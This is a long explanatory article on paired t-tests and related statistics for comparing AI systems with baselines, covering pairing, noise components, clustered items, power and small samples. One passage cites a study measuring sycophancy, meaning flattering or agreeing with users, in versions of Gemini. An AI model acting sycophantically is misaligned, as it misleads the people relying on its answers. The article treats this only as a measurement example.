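# Paired significance tests for comparing AI systems with baselines, and what a very large t-statistic shows

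## What is being tested when an AI system is compared with a baseline?

A paired significance test is a method for judging whether two sets of matched measurements differ by more than chance would readily explain. Doctors use it to compare the same patients before and after a treatment, and AI researchers use it to compare two systems that have answered the same questions. The most common version, the paired t-test, is based on work that William Sealy Gosset did at the Guinness brewery in Dublin and published in 1908 under the name "Student". The test produces a number called the t-statistic, and the further it is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance.

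In an evaluation of an AI system, the unit is the item, which may be a question, a task or a prompt. The system produces an output for each item, and a person or a program scores that output, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, or a rating out of ten. The main result is usually the average score over all the items. This average is hard to interpret alone, because 66% may be a poor score on easy questions but a very good one on hard questions. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model evaluation from the AI company Anthropic, that a score is mostly meaningful in relation to other models' scores. Researchers therefore compare a new system with a baseline, which may be an older model, a simpler method or a group of people.

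Suppose that a new system and a baseline answer the same 1,000 items, and that every answer is either right or wrong:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system right | 560 | 100 | 660 |
| New system wrong | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The new system scores 66% and the baseline 62%. The two systems had the same result on 840 of the items, so the 4-point gap comes entirely from the other 160, of which the new system got 100 right and the baseline got 60 right.

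### How a gap can arise by chance

The new system gave 40 more right answers on these 1,000 items. That is a count, and no statistical test could make it more certain. The uncertainty is in claims that go beyond the count, such as a prediction that the new system would also win on the next 1,000 items. Two equally good systems will seldom tie on a particular set, because the set will usually contain more problems that suit one of them. If the systems were equally good, the 160 items on which they disagreed would behave rather like 160 coin tosses. A fair coin comes up heads 85 times or more in about a quarter of such runs, so a split of 85 to 75 would be weak grounds for preferring either system. It hardly ever comes up heads 100 times or more, so the actual split of 100 to 60 is much stronger grounds for preferring the new system.

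When a test set is small, the random choice of items can reorder a whole leaderboard. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) studies tests in which a model answers questions about marks on an image. It drew 1,000 test sets at random from a single pool, each with 100 items to match the size of an existing benchmark called BLINK. On two kinds of task, judging relative depth and matching corresponding parts of images, the ranking of the models could change completely from one set to another. This is partly because models tend to score between 30% and 60% on such benchmarks, and right-or-wrong scores vary most when the average is near 50%.

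### The population behind the items

Talking about "the next 1,000 items" assumes a source of further items. Miller makes this assumption explicit by treating the items in an evaluation as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population. Each system then has a true average, usually written μ, which is the average score it would get on the whole population. Nobody can observe μ, so the average over 1,000 items serves as an estimate. That estimate depends on which 1,000 items happen to be selected. It also varies by chance if a model answers the same item differently on different attempts, so Miller writes each score as s = x + ε, where x is the model's average on that item over many attempts and ε is the random deviation from that average on a single attempt.

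The usual error bars assume that the test items are a sample from a wider universe of similar questions. If only these 1,000 items mattered, and each system always gave the same answer to a given item, then the scores of 66% and 62% would have no margin of error. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider universe "generalised accuracy".

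Psychologists met the same problem half a century ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a critique of claims about what the language model GPT-4 can do, retells their standard illustration. An experimenter wants to show that some measurement in a language task is higher for nouns than for verbs. He picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them and finds a statistically significant difference in favour of nouns. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in favour of verbs. Both meant to generalise to all nouns and verbs, but their calculations allowed only for the variation between people, not between words. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In an AI evaluation, test items take the place of words, and the calculation must include the variation between items if the conclusion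 is meant to apply to other items. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies this idea to the items of GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning.

### Standard error, t-statistic and p-value

If the new system were tested on many fresh sets of 1,000 items from the same population, its average scores would scatter around μ. The standard error estimates how widely they would scatter, and it can be calculated from a single set of scores. It is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far single scores typically lie from the average, divided by the square root of the number of items. For scores of 0 and 1 that average 0.66, this comes to √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

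A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above it, which gives 63.1% to 68.9% for the new system and 59.0% to 65.0% for the baseline. The 95% is the method's coverage, meaning that if many researchers drew samples and computed intervals this way, and all the assumptions held, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value μ. It is not the probability that μ lies inside any one computed interval. Comparing the systems requires the interval around their difference, which here runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. The overlap between their separate intervals does not show that they perform equally well.

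The null hypothesis is that the average difference between the two systems over the whole population is zero. The t-statistic, about 3.2 for the 1,000 items above, is the average difference in the sample divided by the standard error of that difference. This division matters because the raw size of a gap can mislead, as Miller shows with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 problems and loses by 3.1 points on a programming test of 164. The standard errors of these differences are 0.7 and 2.1 points, so the mathematics gap is more than three standard errors wide and the programming gap only about one and a half. Chance could therefore easily have produced the programming gap, even though it is larger, but is a poor explanation of the mathematics gap.

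A t-statistic can be converted into a p-value, which Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) define in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. With hundreds of items or more, and counting differences in either direction, a t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a p-value of a little under 0.05, the example's 3.2 to about 0.0015, and 5 to less than one in a million. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below a threshold set in advance, most often 0.05. Miller calculates that, on reasonable assumptions, an evaluation needs about 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points at that threshold, and so advises makers of new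 evaluations to include at least 1,000.

### What a p-value is not

The p-value of 0.0015 is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the two systems were equally good. It is not the probability that they are equally good, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test. If a laboratory tries 1,000 changes to a system and 900 of them do nothing, about 45 of those 900 will pass the test at a threshold of 0.05. If 80 of the 100 useful changes also pass, then 45 of the 125 that pass, or 36%, are false positives, even though each has a p-value below 0.05.

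A p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference either. Wasserstein and Lazar warn in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's 2016 guidance, that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough. If the systems disagreed on the same share of items, a gap of 0.4 points on 100,000 items would give about the same t-statistic as the gap of 4 points on 1,000.

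These old warnings have had little effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and teachers of statistics, and found the same misreadings in every group. In one of the studies, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant t-test. In a survey of 562 Dutch students and researchers, about 2% recognised that all six statements about a confidence interval were false, and experience made almost no difference.

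### Items that nobody drew at random

Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation rests on all of its assumptions together, so a tiny p-value may reflect the failure of any one of them and doesn't show which. One of these assumptions is that the items were selected at random, which is false for most AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% of them relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. The review mentions AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a score on its problems is poor evidence about problems with awkward numbers.

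A larger sample shrinks the standard error but does not remove the bias from a skewed selection of items. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which users had rated every response of a language model, so that the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected appeared about twice as often as others, then analysed them as though the sampling had been unbiased. The error in the average persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

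Kawano and colleagues prefer to treat the complete evaluation set as a finite population, rather than assume an infinite one, and pick the items to score from it at random with known probabilities. The error bars then apply to the average over that set and have no bearing on items outside it. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) is similarly strict about benchmarks for AI agents, where the population of interest consists of future submissions. It accepts the results as exact descriptions of the entries that took part, but to generalize beyond them it requires either a sampling frame (a list of everything that could have been selected) or good reason to think the seen and unseen cases are interchangeable.

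Few evaluations could meet that standard. A more modest reading of Miller's population is the items that the same people would have produced by the same procedure if they had continued. This population is much narrower than "mathematics" or "programming", but the reading is still useful, because a gap that would probably vanish in a second batch from the same source hardly deserves an explanation. Many benchmark papers do not rule out even this possibility. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

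### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose that the makers of the new system announce that it "significantly outperforms the baseline at reasoning". A reader may find four claims in that sentence:

1. The scores of the two systems differ on average, by more than chance would readily explain.
2. The difference is large enough to matter to somebody who has to choose between them.
3. The new system is better at the task in general, with other items, other prompts and other ways of scoring.
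4. The new system has more of a named ability, in this case reasoning.

The t-statistic of 3.2 is direct evidence only for the claim about average scores. Whether 4 points matter depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how much the new system costs to run, and the test includes neither. People still infer importance from significance. In one of the studies that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, 35.2% of 418 academic psychologists in Spain agreed that a statistically significant effect is an important one.

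GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but a model can do well on it for other reasons. It consists of grade-school word problems, which a program marks by checking for an exact match with the right answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark with scores so stable that the rankings barely change between runs. Its makers copied the items from a well-known website of programming tutorials, and the top-ranked models are the ones that had seen the site in training. A paired test on that benchmark could give an enormous t-statistic, which would reflect a real difference in how much the models had memorised.

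## How is the paired t-statistic computed, and what does pairing gain?

The calculation begins by turning two columns of scores into one. For each item, the analyst subtracts the baseline's score from the new system's score, and the result is the paired difference, d. In the running example d is +1 on the 100 items that only the new system got right, −1 on the 60 that only the baseline got right, and 0 on the other 840. The rest of the test uses only these 1,000 numbers:

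1. Average the differences. This gives (100 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.04, or 4 points, the same as the gap between the two average scores.
2. Find the standard deviation of the differences. Subtract 0.04 from each one, square the results and add them up, which gives 158.4. Divide by n − 1 = 999 and take the square root, which gives 0.398.
3. Divide by √n to get the standard error: 0.398 / √1,000 = 0.0126, or 1.26 points.
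4. Divide the average difference by its standard error: 0.04 / 0.0126 = 3.18.

In symbols, with d̄ for the average difference and s_d for the standard deviation of the differences:

t = d̄ / (s_d / √n)

Gosset worked out how this ratio is distributed when the standard deviation is estimated from a small sample. With ten items, t has to exceed 2.26 for a p-value below 0.05. With 1,000 items, it has to exceed 1.96, the same as for a normal distribution, so t is effectively a z-score in large evaluations.

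The 840 ties add nothing to the average difference and almost nothing to its spread. For right-or-wrong scores, t is very close to (100 − 60) / √(100 + 60) = 3.16, which depends only on the disagreements. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives this expression from the paired standard error, the bootstrap (which redraws the items many times from the existing set) and the sign test (which treats each disagreement as a coin toss).

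### What happens without pairing

A reader who has only the two published averages cannot do this calculation. The best substitute is to combine the separate standard errors, 1.50 points for the new system and 1.53 for the baseline, into √(1.50² + 1.53²) = 2.14 points. The 4-point gap is then only 1.87 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 8.2 points. The p-value is about 0.06, which misses the usual threshold for significance, although the paired test on the same scores gave a clearly significant result.

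The figure of 2.14 would be correct if each system had answered its own random set of 1,000 items, because the standard error would then have to allow for one system drawing an easier set than the other. Here both systems answered the same items, so an easy set would have raised both scores and had little effect on the difference between them.

The size of this saving follows from a short piece of algebra. Let a and b be the amounts by which the two systems' scores on an item differ from their own averages. The squared deviation of the difference is (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging over the items gives

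Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when the systems tend to do well or badly on the same items. In the example, both systems were right on 56% of items, while two unrelated systems with the same averages would both be right on about 0.66 × 0.62 = 40.9%. The covariance is the difference, 0.151. The variance of the paired difference is 0.224 + 0.236 − 0.302 = 0.158, whereas the unpaired calculation leaves out the last term and uses 0.460. Without pairing, each system would need to answer about 2,900 items to match the precision that pairing gives with 1,000.

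Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ, which is about 0.66 here. When the two systems' scores have similar variances, the paired standard error is √(1 − ρ) times the unpaired one. The averages alone do not reveal ρ, and a great deal can depend on it. All four rows below describe systems that score 66% and 62% on 1,000 items:

| Items both got right | Items on which they disagreed | Correlation | Paired standard error (points) | t |
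|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| 560 | 160 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 409 | 462 | 0.00 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 280 | 720 | −0.56 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

In practice the correlation is usually high enough to help. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's guide, puts it between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular evaluations. By the formula above, that would cut the standard error by 16% to 45%. This reduction requires only access to the item-level scores. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the average difference for each pair of models, with its standard error and the correlation. A leaderboard with one error bar per model cannot provide these figures, because the right error bar depends on which two models the reader compares.

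### When pairing gains little

Pairing helps only to the extent that the two systems tend to score low on the same items. If their scores are uncorrelated across items, pairing makes no difference, and if the correlation is negative, the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. The analyst should still use the paired standard error in that case, because the choice of items pushes the two systems' scores in opposite directions.

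Guessing is one cause of low correlation. Wang found that when models score near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the noise in their differences is close to what unrelated answers would produce. A wide gap in accuracy also limits the correlation. If one system gets 95% of items right and the other 50%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, though detecting a gap that wide rarely requires the extra precision.

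A more common limit is that models are inconsistent from one attempt to the next, and pairing by item does nothing about that.

### Data noise and prediction noise

By the law of total variance, the variances of the two parts of Miller's score, the long-run average x and the random deviation from it, add up:

Var(score) = Var(x) + average of σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the model's scores over repeated attempts at a single item. Wang calls Var(x) data noise, because it comes from which items are in the test, and calls the other term prediction noise. If, as Miller supposes, the model's chance of getting an item right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then data noise is 1/12 and prediction noise is 1/6, so prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance.

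Asking each question K times and averaging the answers divides prediction noise by K but does not change data noise. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The answers to each question must be averaged before the test. An analyst who enters five answers to each of 1,000 questions as 5,000 separate items, instead of 1,000 averages, will get a standard error that is too small.

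For a comparison of two systems, the variance of the paired difference is

ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B

where ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B, the difference between the two systems' long-run averages on an item. Pairing shrinks only ω², because a lucky guess by one system has no connection with a lucky guess by the other. Repeated answers shrink only the other two terms, so the methods work best together. Suppose that a quarter of the 0.158 in the running example is data noise and the rest is prediction noise. With five answers per item from each system, the standard error would fall from 1.26 to about 0.80 points, and if the gap stayed at 4 points, t would rise from 3.2 to about 5.

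Some tests let an analyst remove prediction noise completely. If the model has to answer a multiple-choice question with its first token (a word or piece of a word), the analyst can use the probability it gives the right answer as the score, with no random draw. Miller recommends this wherever possible, but it doesn't work when the model reasons at length before answering. As a result, it now can't be used with some leading models. For example, users cannot turn off this reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

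*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends pairing to the random draws themselves. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to computed probabilities, so two identical copies of a model can give different answers, which a test would record as disagreements. If both copies use the same random numbers, their answers match. For models that are similar but not identical, sharing the random numbers makes their scores more strongly correlated without changing the expected average difference. On college computer science questions, comparing two small Llama models this way took 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in their scores with the same accuracy, and the reduction reached 75% for more similar pairs. For very different models there was almost no gain. The method as tested also requires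 models with the same vocabulary of tokens and access to their token probabilities, so it suits a developer comparing versions of its own model better than an outsider comparing two companies' products.

### How large the two kinds of noise are

Miller gave the formulas but few measurements. Wang filled much of that gap by using item-level results from many models on many evaluations to make a paired comparison of every two models, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For each pair, Wang calculated the total noise and, where there were several answers per item, its two components.

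The total turned out to be predictable. On most evaluations the paired standard error was roughly equal to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so that

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the model's average score. When the two models have similar averages, this amounts to a correlation of about 0.5, in the middle of the range that Anthropic reported. A reader with only a published average can use the rule to get a rough paired test. In the running example it gives 1.50 points where the exact figure is 1.26, and so a t of about 2.7. That is cruder than the proper calculation but much closer to it than the unpaired 1.87.

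Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, at least at the ordinary levels of randomness at which people run models. This is plausible, since models trained on similar data by similar methods tend to find the same items hard, and pairing removes most of the variation that they share. What remains is largely inconsistency, which repeated answers can reduce. Wang works this through for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

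| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either improvement alone brings the threshold down from 11 points to 8, and the two together bring it down to between 2 and 4.

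In a second example, Wang compared two training runs of a coding model that began from the same saved copy, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for a model to fix. One run scored higher at every stage of training, but every score came from the same 500 items, so the steady lead is no evidence about how the runs would compare on other items. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference. The paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, still short of significance, and averaging each item's scores over five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5. Averaging therefore multiplied z by about 2.1, close to the factor of √5, or about 2.2, expected if prediction noise were the only noise. The companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points for training runs on this benchmark, of which data noise accounts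 for only 0.22.

These measurements are limited to tests with right or wrong answers. Wang also did not correct for clustered items, and doing so would widen the intervals on SWE-bench, among others. Data noise this small is hard to estimate, because an average of a few answers still contains prediction noise. With five answers per item on a mathematics test, Wang's estimate of the paired data noise was off by 70% until a correction removed the remaining prediction noise.

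Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang imagines one model that has a 10% chance of solving any problem, and another that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second has a much higher average, but if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the first can keep trying until it has solved every problem, while the second stays at 50%. A test on averaged scores would favour the second model, which is correct for the averages, even though the first is better for that job.

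### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting a model's temperature to zero to eliminate prediction noise. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of tokens. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time and prediction noise disappears, but data noise can increase. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At a temperature of 1, data noise is 1/12 and prediction noise is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At zero, the model is always right on questions where its chance was above a half and always wrong on the others, so prediction noise is gone but data noise triples to 1/4. The total for a single answer is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

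Wang observed this trade in real results. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

A lower temperature can also change the score. If the model's chance of being right varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, its average score is 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero. An evaluation at zero would then give a precise score that applies only to users who also set the temperature to zero. Many developers no longer have that option. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a user requests a non-default temperature.

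### How many items a comparison needs

The same variances determine how large a test has to be. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Miller's formula for the number of items is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true difference the researchers want to detect. For a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

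Miller's figure of 969 items for a difference of 3 points assumes that ω² is 1/9 and prediction noise is zero: 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969. Miller derives the 1/9 from two scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5, but those numbers give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so the answer should be about 727. The assumption of no prediction noise matters far more than this error. With one right-or-wrong answer per item and the same spread of difficulty, each model adds 1/6 to the variance, and the requirement rises to about 3,600 items. The systems in the running example disagree much less often than that calculation implies, so comparing them would take about 1,380 items. The advice to include at least 1,000 is best treated as a minimum.

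When the number of items is fixed, the formula can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test has an 80% chance of finding. It equals 2.80 standard errors, which in the running example is about 3.5 points with pairing and 6.0 without. The last column of the HumanEval table uses a looser standard of 1.96 standard errors, and a true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time. In Miller's example of a test with 198 items, using ten answers per item instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, or from about 12.9 to 6.8 with the slip corrected.

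Some fields test on far fewer questions than they need. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) examines research on answering questions about long videos, where researchers try to choose the best few frames to show a model. Papers in this field report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions, but Lin found that the minimum detectable effect with 200 questions is between 8.3 and 10.4 points. Lin's own method, which combined frame selection with a transcript of the speech, beat evenly spaced frames by 6.5 points on the first 200 questions of a benchmark but by only 1.7 on all 900. When Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the 900, evenly spaced frames did better in more than a third of them. With 200 questions, a result is significant only if the observed gap is about 6 points or more, so a method with a true gain of 2 points could reach significance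 only if the test overstated that gain by a factor of about three or more.

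## When do the test's assumptions fail, and what can replace it?

Anyone can put two columns of scores into the formula for t and get a number out. Converting that number into a p-value requires three things of the paired differences:

- They are independent, so a surprisingly large difference on one item is no guide to the difference on another.
- Their variance is finite.
- There are enough of them for their average to be roughly normal. This means that if researchers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, the averages would form a bell curve.

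The assumption of finite variance rarely fails, because scores on a bounded scale, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 10, always satisfy it. It is riskier for measures with no upper limit, such as the time or money that an AI agent spends on a task, because a few enormous values can dominate the average even in a large sample.

### The scores need not be normal

With a large sample, the t-test works even if the scores don't follow a bell curve, contrary to a common belief. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent values with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the values themselves. In the running example, the differences are far from normal because 84% of them are 0, yet the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0015, close to the value of about 0.002 from an exact calculation with 160 coin tosses. The shape of the differences matters mainly in small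 samples, where Gosset's distribution is exact only if the differences are normal.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in eight versions of Google's Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings failed a check for normality, as ratings on such a scale nearly always do in a large sample, so Keough avoided t-tests, citing a 2018 guide to significance testing in language research by Dror and colleagues. For some other comparisons, Keough used analysis of variance, which also assumes normality, arguing that 8,830 responses were enough for the central limit theorem to apply. That argument is good, and it would also have justified t-tests.

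### Items that come in groups

The real problem with Keough's data was independence. The 8,830 responses came from only 350 prompts, because every version of Gemini answered every prompt under three sets of instructions, and responses to the same prompt tended to get similar ratings. The intra-class correlation, r, measures this similarity. It is 0 if responses in a group are no more alike than responses in general, and 1 if they are identical. With m responses in each group, the true variance of the average exceeds the usual estimate by a factor called the design effect:

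design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Keough had about 25 responses per prompt and an r of 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15. The 8,830 responses were therefore equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones, and Keough acknowledges that the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. That correction is probably too large for comparisons between generations of Gemini, because they all answered the same prompts and much of the effect of a difficult prompt cancels out. When Keough repeated one such comparison with a paired test on the 350 prompts, the test statistic fell only from 294 to 243.

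Miller deals with groups by using a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For paired differences it is

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ (d − d̄) within the cluster ]² )

The analyst sums each cluster's deviations from the overall average, squares these totals, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, the totals are large, which makes the standard error large too. When the items in a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as a single item.

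Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
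|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

These ratios are for the scores of single models and may be smaller for paired differences, because a passage that is hard for both systems lowers both scores. But if one system is better at passages about sport and the other at passages about history, the differences will still be correlated within each passage.

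Even a slight correlation matters when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives design effects of 1.9 for clusters of ten and 3.4 for clusters of 25 when r is only 0.1. If the 1,000 items in the running example were ten questions on each of 100 passages, and the differences had that correlation, t would fall from 3.2 to 2.3. With 25 questions on each of 40 passages, it would fall to 1.7, which is no longer significant.

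The clustered formula needs many clusters because it estimates the variance from their totals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives the usual minimum as about 50. It reports that with only 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

### Repeated answers are not new items

A model's repeated answers to one prompt are also a cluster, which can be very large because extra answers are easy to generate. Suppose researchers collect 100 answers from each system to each of only 20 prompts. The new system leads by 4 points on average, but its lead varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correct test averages the difference within each prompt and uses those 20 averages. The standard error is 20/√20 = 4.5 points, so t is 0.9, which is no evidence of a general advantage.

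Now suppose an analyst pairs the individual answers and treats them as 2,000 separate differences. If the variance of a system's answers to a single prompt is typically 0.2, these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.66. The standard error is then 1.5 points and t is 2.7. With 1,000 answers to each prompt, the analyst's t would be about 8.6, while the correct t would still be only 0.9.

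*GYROval* equates this mistake with pseudoreplication, the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term for treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from separate units. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, points out that answers collected in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs. With many such answers, the inflated t-statistic can still show that two systems differ on these 20 prompts, but it provides very little evidence about how they would compare on other prompts.

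*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines clusters more strictly, grouping a prompt with all its paraphrases and every answer to any of them. On one set of tests, this rule reduced 195 nominally different prompts to 75. Counting every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise recommends planning the sample size in independent units, not responses, before collecting any data.

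### Seven pairs from three tasks

Sometimes the rows of a table are not a sample of anything. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of how well language models carry out statistical analysis. It includes 30 open-ended tasks with no single right answer, so an LLM judge rates each report on seven dimensions, such as structure, use of data and innovativeness. To check that the ratings could distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one, Zhu, Ding and colleagues ran two models of clearly different capacity, Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on three of the tasks. They averaged each model's ratings across the tasks, which left seven pairs, one for each dimension. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, and took the p-value of 0.016 as support for the reliability of their method.

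Qwen3-235B scored higher on all seven dimensions. That is the most one-sided result possible with seven pairs, and its two-sided p-value under this test is 2/2⁷ = 1/64, or 0.016, the smallest the test can give for seven pairs. The p-value would have been the same whether Qwen3-235B led slightly or by a wide margin on each dimension. A paired t-test does take account of the size of the leads, and on the same seven pairs it gives a t of about 7.1 and a p-value of about 0.0004.

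Both p-values treat the dimensions as independent units, but they are not independent. All seven ratings describe the same reports, so a report that is poor because its code failed will probably lose marks on several dimensions. Zhu and colleagues also did not draw the seven dimensions from a larger population. The independent units are the three tasks, and with three pairs the smallest possible p-value from the Wilcoxon test is 2/2³, or 0.25. Qwen3-235B may well be the better model, since its leads ranged from 15 to 38 points out of 100, but three tasks could not have produced a significant result on this test.

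### How small is too small?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), simulated small evaluations so that the true accuracies were known. For paired comparisons, they drew two models' true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, along with a usually positive correlation, and generated right and wrong answers to match. They did this for 100 pairs of models and created 200 test sets for each pair at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then calculated intervals for the difference in accuracy by several methods and counted how many contained the true difference.

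With few items, the usual paired intervals and bootstrap intervals contained the true difference much less often than they should have. Intervals from a Bayesian model had close to the correct coverage at every sample size. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem had a coverage of only 92.5% in a similar simulation of single models.

The usual method also fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The scores then have a standard deviation of zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval has zero width, as though the model's accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues found real results like this on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics exam. The same problem can affect paired differences. If two systems have identical results on 20 items, the calculated interval runs from 0 to 0, yet two systems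 that disagree on 10% of all items would show no disagreement in a sample of 20 about 12% of the time. If the new system is right and the baseline is wrong on every item, the standard error is again zero and t is infinite.

The simulations may make the paired t-test look somewhat worse than it is, for three reasons:

- The paired intervals that Bowyer and colleagues tested use the normal multiplier of 1.96 and not Gosset's larger ones for small samples. When they tried Gosset's on models tested separately, coverage improved, but the smallest samples gave intervals more than 100 points wide.
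- The simulated data came from the same distributions that the Bayesian model assumed, which guarantees it the right coverage on average. With data from other distributions, its intervals were sometimes too wide, but its coverage was generally no worse than that of the usual method.
- When the two models were equally accurate, the paired and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian advantage appeared as the gap between the models widened. A false positive can occur only when there is no gap, so these results are stronger evidence against the usual intervals for wide gaps than against the significance test.

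Miller is more favourable to the central limit theorem and recommends it for any evaluation whose scores have finite variance and that has "a large number of questions". Miller does not say how large, but uses the method in an example with HumanEval's 164 problems. Bowyer and colleagues would avoid it below a few hundred items, though they deliberately set no exact limit. The papers agree about benchmarks with thousands of independent items, where all the methods give nearly the same intervals. They also agree that an analysis should use pairing and allow for clusters. Neither recommends the bootstrap for ordinary averages. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues found its coverage poor in small samples.

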